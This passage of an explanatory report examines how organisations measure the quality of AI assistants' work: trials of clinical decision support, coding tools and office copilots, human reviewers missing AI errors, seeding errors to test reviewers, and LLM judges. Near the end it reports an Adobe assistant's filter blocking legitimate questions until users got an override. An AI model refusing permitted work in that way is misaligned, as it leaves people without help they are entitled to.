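A later randomised trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and tracked how they fared. Expert reviewers again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool, and those clinicians had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis. Treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool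 and 2.0% of the others.

Those percentages are slightly worse for the AI group, but the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The trial found no clear difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, although that comparison included few patients. Independent reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the tool.

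The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied. A manager who looked only at those two measures would have seen no reason to keep AI Consult, even though the records had improved and antibiotic spending had fallen by about $0.15 per patient, more than the language model's cost of $0.04 per patient.

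## What happens to quality when programmers and office staff work faster?

Programmers and office staff often produce work that colleagues build on, so a fault may take up someone else's time weeks or months later. Suppose a programmer at the company in the running example uses an AI assistant to write the code that calculates refund deadlines, and finishes in three hours instead of five. The code passes its tests and goes live the same day. Five months later, a colleague spends six hours finding out why the code gives the wrong date for orders that arrive in two parcels. The company has lost four hours overall, but it records two hours saved in one month and an ordinary repair in another.

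Office documents have even less protection against errors than code does, because nobody runs automated tests on a briefing. A wrong figure can go unnoticed until a reader checks it or acts on it.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once and run tests. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's history, and matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file.

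The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over the same months. If warnings about the code rose from 100 to 150 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 115 in the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be 35 additional warnings. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor. Their trends were similar before adoption, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

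He et al. measured speed by counting lines of code and commits (saved sets of changes). They measured quality with software that scans code for possible faults and scores how hard the code is to follow.

| Measure | Average change after adoption | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | Up 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, then no clear gain |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Three to five times as many in the first month, with the gain gone after two |
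| Warnings | +30.3% | Throughout the six months after adoption |
| Complexity | +41.6% | Throughout the six months after adoption |

A manager who judged Cursor after six weeks would have seen a large gain in speed and had little reason to expect it to disappear.

Most of the problem was that the projects had more code; the extra warnings don't mean that Cursor wrote worse code line for line. When He and colleagues accounted for the projects' growing size, the effect on warnings disappeared and the effect on complexity fell to about 9%. People still have to maintain the additional code, however.

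More complex code also slowed later work, but not by enough to explain why the speed gain vanished. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. Projects kept a speed gain in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, which fits this explanation. However, developers may also be more likely to edit settings when they are busy.

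Warnings and complexity scores don't measure how many faults harmed anyone, and some warnings are false alarms. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so they may have had less formal review than company projects. The data end in August 2025, and developers could choose among models from several companies, so the results describe a mix of tools from 2024 to mid-2025.

A later study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), looked at coding agents that work more autonomously. It found lasting speed gains only in projects that had not already been using an AI code editor, but maintainability risks rose in both groups.

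### More code for colleagues to review

*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. DORA is Google's research programme on how organisations build and release software. The survey compares people who use AI more with otherwise similar people who use it less. According to a passage quoted by RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, heavier users report being more effective and working for better-performing organisations, but also more "software delivery instability", which means that new releases more often fail or need unplanned repairs.

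In the 2024 survey, heavier AI use was associated with lower throughput, which is roughly how quickly and how often a team releases changes. In 2025 it was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. The survey did not follow individual teams, so it can't show how long either effect lasts or rule out that people on teams with unstable software turn to AI more.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of engineers' work and their use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. After firms adopted AI agents, engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are batches of code that a colleague reviews before release. But the number of completed tasks rose only slightly,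 and the increase was not statistically significant. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%.

Some of the extra code was delayed in review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of submissions needed revision. A firm that measures only how fast its engineers write code will count the time they save but not the time their colleagues spend improving it. The tasks did not get longer, according to the researchers' predictions of how long each would take, so harder tasks probably don't explain why output rose only slightly.

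The extra revisions could mean that AI-assisted code had more faults, or that reviewers trusted it less and checked it more closely. In either case, faults that reviewers catch do not reach customers, so some of the lost time may have gone into improving quality.

Chen and Stratton received funding from a Harvard Kennedy School programme on inequality, Schmidt Sciences, and a fellowship run by the payments company Stripe. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, supplied the data and checked the paper only for confidential information. In its summary of an earlier version, based on 500 companies, Jellyfish wrote that code quality "doesn't seem to be suffering", but the August 2026 version is less reassuring about agents.

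*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains in writing code only partly carried through to released software. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Apart from the DORA survey, these studies used records of work, but many organisations ask staff how much time they have saved. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested how reliable such answers are in a trial between February and June 2025. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

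Tasks took developers 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). According to METR (2026), the developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points on average, which implies they thought AI had cut their time by about a fifth. A company that surveyed them would have recorded a time saving.

The slowdown is probably out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

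METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the developers who most valued AI often refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

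Some developers told METR that their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, for example in code quality or the number of tests they wrote. Even a precise estimate of the time saved would therefore compare work of unequal quality.

Self-reported gains have since grown. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might, for example, build an elaborate dashboard that matters little to the project. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result.

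Estimates from work logs also vary widely. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members' use of Claude Code in January 2026 and estimate how long the tasks would have taken without AI. These estimates implied that AI made the tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, but the researcher treated this as a soft upper bound and thought the real productivity gain was substantially lower.

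The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. Quality was easy to measure by whether the program ran faster. Because every participant had AI, the pilot shows how much a better model helped but not how much AI helped overall.

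The 19% slowdown is not a sound estimate for today's tools. The 40-point gap is still a good reason to check what people say about their own speed, especially because METR has not repeated that comparison with newer models in a trial it considers reliable.

### Minutes saved in the civil service

The UK government relied on self-reported time savings in its largest trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. Between September and December 2024, 20,000 staff at 12 public organisations had licences. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day, based on 7,115 survey responses. Staff chose from ranges that ran from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts used the midpoint of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes.

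The trial was partly meant to find out whether AI tools improved the quality of work, but the evidence on quality was users' opinions. Many said their work had improved, while some worried about incorrect information. Nobody scored the documents they produced. The evaluators also could not establish how staff spent the time they saved.

One participating department, the Department for Business and Trade, published *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The evaluation analysed diaries from 300 of the department's roughly 1,000 licence holders, 82% of whom had volunteered for the pilot. Staff estimated how long each task took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. If they threw the output away, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time spent as a loss. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned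 a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

The department then watched 11 people do short tasks in February and March 2025, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results from one to five. Accuracy meant answering the questions correctly, and quality covered things like tone and presentation.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot / without | Quality with Copilot / without | Minutes with Copilot / without |
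|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4.0 / 2.5 | 4.0 / 3.0 | 12:37 / 41:34 |
| Writing an email | 4.3 / 4.0 | 4.7 / 3.5 | 7:30 / 7:43 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 25:01 / 20:33 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 1.5 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 10:47 / 18:30 |

Copilot users summarised reports better and much faster. They also made slides almost eight minutes faster, but the slides were far less accurate. Judged by time alone, both tasks would count as successes. In Excel, Copilot users were slower and less accurate, even though diary keepers had reported saving time on data analysis.

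Each group had only two or three people, too few to estimate how often Copilot makes slides worse. The same three Copilot users did both the Excel and PowerPoint tasks, and the slide presented the results of the Excel analysis, so one person's poor spreadsheet could have lowered both sets of scores. The department itself advises caution about the results. But each session lasted only about an hour, so an organisation can start checking quality without taking up much staff time.

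The diaries were less useful for finding errors. When asked whether Copilot had ever presented false or misleading information as fact, 22% of respondents said yes and 43% said no. The 43% may include people who missed mistakes as well as people who received only accurate answers. Interviewees said they didn't always check outputs thoroughly, especially if they weren't going to share them. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on this.

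In the Department for Work and Pensions trial mentioned earlier, Arzilli and colleagues improved on the cross-government survey by comparing 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 staff who did not have it, adjusting for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. But users had volunteered or been nominated, the department had no measurements from before the trial, and staff still reported both time and quality themselves.

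All three evaluations tested the Copilot of late 2024 and early 2025. Current models are much more capable but still make mistakes in office work. Hong (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

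## Does the person who reviews the output catch the errors?

Organisations often respond to concerns about AI assistants' mistakes by saying that a person checks every draft. Ontario's minister said this about AI medical scribes, although the approved systems did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked. How well this check protects against mistakes depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which the success metrics described so far don't include.

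### How many errors reviewers catch

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply that the doctors could edit before "sending". The researchers had planted an error in four of the drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, so a single unusually hard one can't explain the result. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

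The test was small, with only four faulty drafts, and the doctors may have been less careful because they knew no real patient would read their replies. But 22% of the drafts were faulty, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the doctors had plenty of chances to become suspicious.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collected published figures for human reviewers and found detection rates from about 25% to 92%, depending on the task and on whether the reviewer had the source to compare. Biro's doctors, who did not have the source, were near the bottom of that range. In *For the record*, human review of speech-recognition notes cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That reduction of about 88% is near the top of the range, but speech recognition often leaves a garbled word that a reader can spot without any source.

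Specialists can be good at catching errors when they have more time and a harder case. In the randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, published in February 2026, general cardiologists assessed patients with help from AMIE, Google's experimental medical model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified the fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. However, the 6.5% figure is based on the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any fabrications they believed.

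Less skilled staff may struggle to tell good suggestions from bad ones, as the lowest-rated support workers at Alibaba and the health workers in Kano seem to have done.

### Trusting a source that is usually right

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the bias's size. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

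| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they think is from an AI, not how a real product performs. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article, cites a study that found a similar problem in ordinary care. Clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

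Following an assistant's advice is often sensible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnosis task with 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than no advice. A reviewer who accepts everything from an assistant that is right 99 times in 100 will be right just as often and will finish early, but one customer or patient in 100 will bear the consequences of an error.

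Wrong text can mislead reviewers, as wrong mammogram ratings and heart-trace readings can. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's written suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident prose worsens automation bias more than a bare category does, but found no study that tested this directly.

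### Rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers may also miss errors because they rarely see one. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The same thing happens to experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 images in a single session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the service had missed.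 The two settings differed in other ways, but if anything the radiologists had more reason to concentrate when they thought the patients were real.

People can miss a much larger share of targets when the targets are even rarer. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The serious errors in the running example occur in 0.02% of conversations.

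*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people can tell targets from distractors about as well when targets are rare as when they are common, but they demand more evidence before reporting a rare one, so they raise fewer false alarms and miss more targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

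These experiments tested people on letters on a screen, road hazards, luggage and medical images, not prose, and a written error is a different kind of target. "Sixty days" looks as normal on the page as "thirty days", so a reviewer has to know or look up the policy to see that it is wrong, and an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. The doctors in Biro's study missed two-thirds of the errors even though more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so something other than rarity must explain most of those misses.

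The effect may also be weaker in offices. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right, and staff who review drafts rarely get such feedback. The smaller studies also reported more extreme results, which can happen when journals favour striking findings. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, the opposite happens, and people start to count borderline examples as clear ones become rare. A reviewer who seldom sees a wrong deadline might start correcting commas. Rarity probably does make serious written errors harder to catch, but the miss rates from images don't transfer to text.

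### Why fewer corrections can be good or bad news

Some organisations use the edit rate, the share of drafts or words that staff change, as a sign of quality. Suppose the drafts contain *e* errors and reviewers catch a share *d* of them. The organisation then sees *e* × *d* corrections, while *e* × (1 − *d*) errors get through. Corrections could fall because the drafts contain fewer errors or because reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

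Suppose the company in the running example also uses its assistant to draft 10,000 emails a month, which staff read before sending. They correct 240 errors in January and 120 in June.

| Month and explanation | Errors in the drafts | Share caught | Corrections the company sees | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 400 | 60% | 240 | 160 |
| June, if the drafts have improved | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
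| June, if staff read less carefully | 400 | 30% | 120 | 280 |

The company's records look the same in both versions of June, but three and a half times as many errors reach customers in one as in the other.

A better assistant makes fewer errors, but reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them, because they trust the assistant more and encounter errors less often. If the drafts improved from 400 errors to 200 while the share caught fell from 60% to 30%, 140 errors would reach customers instead of 160. Halving the errors in the drafts would reduce the errors that reach customers by only an eighth. If the share caught fell below 20%, more errors would reach customers than before.

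That reversal can happen only where review was good to begin with. If reviewers already miss at least half of the errors, halving the errors in the drafts can't increase the number that get through, even if the reviewers stop reading altogether. An organisation whose staff perform like Biro's doctors therefore has less reason to worry that a better model will let more errors through.

Real edit rates are harder still to interpret, because people edit for reasons other than errors, such as to add a finding or use a phrase they prefer. In the pilot that Taylor described, physicians had concerns about 32% of the drafts they assessed, but they edited about 85% of notes, according to the supplier's data. The two figures cover different sets of notes, but the gap suggests that physicians changed roughly half of all drafts without having any concern about them.

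Counting how often staff use a draft has the same weakness. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the replies an AI drafted for them. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital system refined its prompts. Staff probably found the new drafts more helpful, but the log records the same click whether or not they read the draft first.

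### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A company can distinguish better drafts from less careful reading by adding a known number of errors to the drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct. The share of these seeded errors they correct is an estimate of *d*. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 seeded errors in June and correct 120 real ones, the drafts probably contained about 120 ÷ 0.30 = 400 real errors, of which about 280 reached customers. If they catch 60 of the 100 and correct the same 120 real ones, the drafts probably contained about 200.

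The precision depends on the number of seeded errors, *s*. The 95% margin on either side of the estimate is roughly

1.96 × √(*d* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *s*).

The table applies this to a case where reviewers catch 30% of the seeded errors and correct 120 real ones. It does not account for chance variation in the 120.

| Seeded errors | Plausible range for the share caught | Implied number of real errors in the drafts |
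|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% to 50% | 240 to 1,200 |
| 100 | 21% to 39% | about 310 to 570 |
| 400 | 26% to 34% | about 350 to 470 |

Twenty planted errors are too few to be very useful. A hundred are enough to distinguish a team that catches 30% of them from one that catches 60%, but not to rank the team's members, since 20 reviewers would see only five each. Evans and colleagues used 50 cancers, which puts the service's miss rate between about 17% and 43%. That rate describes all 14 radiologists as a group, because the researchers could not control who saw which case.

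The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the seeded errors resemble real ones. People who invent errors tend to invent obvious ones, which would make the reviewers look better than they are. A set that contains only wrong dates can't show whether reviewers notice omissions, so some of the seeded drafts should have an important sentence missing.

Too many seeded errors would also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Evans and colleagues added their cases slowly enough that the share of images with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. If the assistant in the running example wrote drafts for staff instead of answering customers directly, its 50,000 drafts a month would contain ten serious errors. Adding 100 in one month would make serious errors eleven times as common. Adding the same 100 over a year would not quite double the number of serious errors, but the company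 would have to wait a year for the result.

No seeded error may reach a real person, and the mammogram study shows how to prevent this. Each inserted case had a fictitious name, date of birth and identity number, and the researchers blocked it from any official report. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal finding on one of these cases learned then that it was a test. All the radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, but they didn't know which cases were false.

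For customer emails, the equivalent is an invented customer whose email address belongs to the company. If a reviewer misses the error and presses "send", the reply goes to a test mailbox. The mail system should separately block any draft on the list of seeded drafts, so that one mistake in the set-up can't cause harm. The company also needs to keep these exchanges out of its customer records, its statistics and any data it uses to train the assistant.

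Planting errors to test reviewers is harder with medical scribes, because the doctor who reviews the note was in the room. The doctor will recognise an invented patient at once, and if a false sentence is planted in a real patient's note, only software would keep it out of the medical record. Simulated consultations with actors avoid that danger, but the doctors then know they are being tested. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note, so reviewing 100 seeded notes would take seven and a half hours.

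### What might help reviewers catch more

Seeded errors may improve detection as well as measure it. Many countries require airports to project false images of weapons into X-rays of travellers' bags and to tell screeners immediately when they spot one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, using 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The researchers mixed 50 extra images that all contained a T into 250 ordinary ones, and told the students after each extra image whether they were right. With the extra images, the students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary ones, and false alarms barely increased.

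The benefit depended on what the researchers had seeded. When students searched for both a T and an O, their improvement on each letter rose with the number of extra images that contained it. A company that seeds only wrong deadlines may therefore train its staff to check deadlines and little else. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

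A sign-off box, which the reviewer must tick before a draft goes out, takes much less work. It records that someone approved the draft, and if the system also stores the time, a manager can see that a reviewer approved a two-page note after four seconds. But a tick is weak evidence that the reviewer read the draft. The red alerts at Penda's clinics in Nairobi also required a click, and clinicians still ignored many of them until Penda coached its staff and improved the software.

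Linking each statement to its source should help reviewers catch errors, because it makes checking easier, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. The same review reports that explanations for an AI's advice don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A link to the moment in a recording when a patient named a drug is better than an explanation, because the doctor can listen to it. But links may reassure a reviewer who never opens them, and they don't reveal omissions, because a missing statement has no link. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the source and check whether the draft covers it. Organisations now give this job, among others, to automated checkers.

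A second reviewer helps if the two miss different errors. *Errors in visual search* suggests that when a target is clearly visible, people miss it almost entirely at random, so a second look has a fresh chance of finding it. If each of two reviewers independently caught a third of the errors, together they would catch

1 − (2/3 × 2/3) = 56%.

Adding a second reviewer would help less if both people trust the assistant, because they will tend to believe the same plausible sentence. Becker and colleagues note that studies of pairs searching for rare targets have had mixed results on whether a second person helps.

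*Errors in visual search* also concludes that random misses may be hard to reduce except with more time and attention. In one of the experiments that Becker and colleagues review, a forced delay before each answer did not get rid of the problem. Staff therefore need time in which they are expected to check and have nothing else to do. At 4.5 minutes a note, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day needs an hour and a half for checking, and an organisation that bought the assistant to save time will be reluctant to give that time back.

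## What counts as an error, and can a machine do the counting?

An organisation that can't spare staff to check drafts can use a second language model, called an LLM judge. Either way, somebody has to write the review standard, which defines what counts as an error. If a doctor says that a patient probably has gastroenteritis and the note reads "gastroenteritis", one reviewer will count an error and another will see a fair summary. Choices like this can change the same assistant's error rate severalfold.

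### A census of three medical scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much the review standard matters. The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, one of which wrote two notes per consultation, for a total of 565 notes. The consultations were 57 recordings of UK clinicians with actors, 45 simulated US visits and 40 that the researchers wrote, so no real patients took part.

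AI models did almost all of the counting.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible errors that Claude Opus 5 proposed in twelve searches of every note | 13,678 |
| Those that the same model rated important enough to review | 5,898 |
| Those that survived a review by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 | 618 |
| Notes with at least one surviving error | 177 of 565 (31.3%) |

In the review, two models each read the whole note and transcript, with instructions to reject a candidate error if there was any defensible reason to. If they disagreed, a third model decided. The 95% confidence interval for the share of notes with an error is 27.0% to 35.6%. Different searches often found the same mistake, so the 618 findings amount to roughly 265 separate errors.

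The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. One note halved a dose of paracetamol, and another replaced a patient's ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The next group was invented identities. When a patient's name was unclear in a recording, one scribe gave it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Two of the three scribes also described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

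Some of these errors would be less common in a hospital. The scribes had no patient records, and a system linked to the record would already have the patient's name. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The share also ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% across the four sets of consultations, so the overall figure depends on the mix the researchers chose. There were no human-written notes of the same consultations, so the census can't show whether the scribes did better or worse than doctors.

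Fox and colleagues did the work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI and stands to gain if buyers worry about unmeasured errors. They used none of Composo's products to count the errors, and they published their instructions to the models and all 618 findings. They did not name the scribes or release the notes, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't check the figures for each product.

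The human checks were small. A physician on the research team reviewed 21 of the 618 findings and upheld 20, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The researchers had also mixed in 13 candidates that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. The AI reviewers may have rejected many real errors, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown. The clinicians rejected only one of 46 items, so the checks can't show which explanation is right.

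### The same notes under a more lenient instruction

Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with their 1,295 candidate errors. They kept the evidence and settings the same but now told the model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates counted as errors | Notes with at least one error |
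|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

An evaluator could therefore report that about a quarter of the same notes contain an error or that nearly all do, and neither figure is the true rate. A hospital that wants to know how often a note could endanger a patient has good reason to use a strict standard, while a team improving its note templates may prefer a lenient one. The choice of model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction.

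The instruction also changed which kinds of error were counted. For text under the wrong heading, the strict review upheld 4.3% of candidates and the lenient one 88.5%. Counting omissions requires a similar choice, because clinical notes often repeat information. If a patient's allergy is missing from the allergy section but appears in the history, a reviewer has to decide whether the note omitted it. The researchers examined 40 omissions that the strict review had rejected and found that ten were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

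Such decisions may explain part of the disagreement between published audits. Omissions were 23% of the errors in the census, compared with more than half in the earlier tests of scribes. But 15.4% of the census notes had at least one omission, which is close to the 18% that Taylor's physicians found in their own drafts. Omissions' share of errors differs so much between studies partly because it depends on how many other errors each study counted.

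Scribe suppliers have found the same effect in their own products. Fox and colleagues cite one supplier's study in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once the researchers accepted clinically reasonable inferences. In another, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. A hospital comparing scribes with advertised error rates of 6% and 24% may therefore be seeing a difference between the reviewers rather than the scribes.

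### Reviewers who share a standard still disagree

People apply the same written standard differently, so having one doesn't guarantee consistent counts. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether possible errors in medical notes were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another study, two people scored each of 220 emergency-department notes on the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, the nine-part form described earlier. The correlation between the two scores was 0.07, so one person's score barely helped predict the other's.

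Disagreement like this can hide a change in the assistant. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings. One reviewer scored every batch. A second joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower on average.

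After adjustment for who was reviewing, the agent's score rose by 0.48 standard deviations from 9 May to 10 August. The raw average rose by only 0.13, because the stricter reviewer's arrival lowered it by 0.34. Over the whole period the raw trend was flat, so a manager who read the raw averages would have concluded that months of engineering work had achieved nothing. However, support tickets complaining about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about other technical problems, which suggests the work did help.

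Subtracting a fixed amount from one reviewer's scores would not have solved the problem, because the gap between reviewers depended on what they were judging. The two main reviewers were 1.40 standard deviations apart on delays, where they had to decide how long a pause was too long, but they agreed on whether the video had frozen. The reviewer who gave lower scores also reported fewer critical failures, 2.0% compared with 5.0%.

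Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer throughout, so that a company can measure and remove the differences between reviewers. This doesn't help if all the reviewers become more lenient together. To detect that, the company could slip some old outputs back into the queue and see whether they get the same scores as before.

### Grading errors by severity

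A plain count of errors gives a misspelt name the same weight as a wrong dose. The Adobe team whose early assistant had an error rate above 50% therefore graded errors by what the user experiences.

| Severity | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (worst) | The answer looks right but is wrong | A convincing explanation that the assistant made up |
| 1 | The answer looks wrong, and rephrasing the question doesn't help | A generic error message |
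| 2 | The answer looks wrong, but the user can rephrase and get a correct one | A misunderstood question |

*Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) gives the Adobe team's goal as a severity-0 rate below 5%. Reviewers found the severity scale hard to apply, because an answer that looks wrong to an expert may look fine to a beginner. The team therefore replaced the single severity judgement with a series of narrower questions that determine the rating, and experts settle disagreements. The team says this made the ratings more stable but gives no figures.

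The scale also captures improvements that don't change the language model. In their 2024 paper, Maharaj and colleagues describe a filter that stopped the assistant from answering questions outside its subject. The filter prevented many convincing wrong answers, but it also blocked some legitimate questions. Adobe added a button that let users override the filter, which turned a severity-1 error into a severity-2 error but would not have changed a plain error count.

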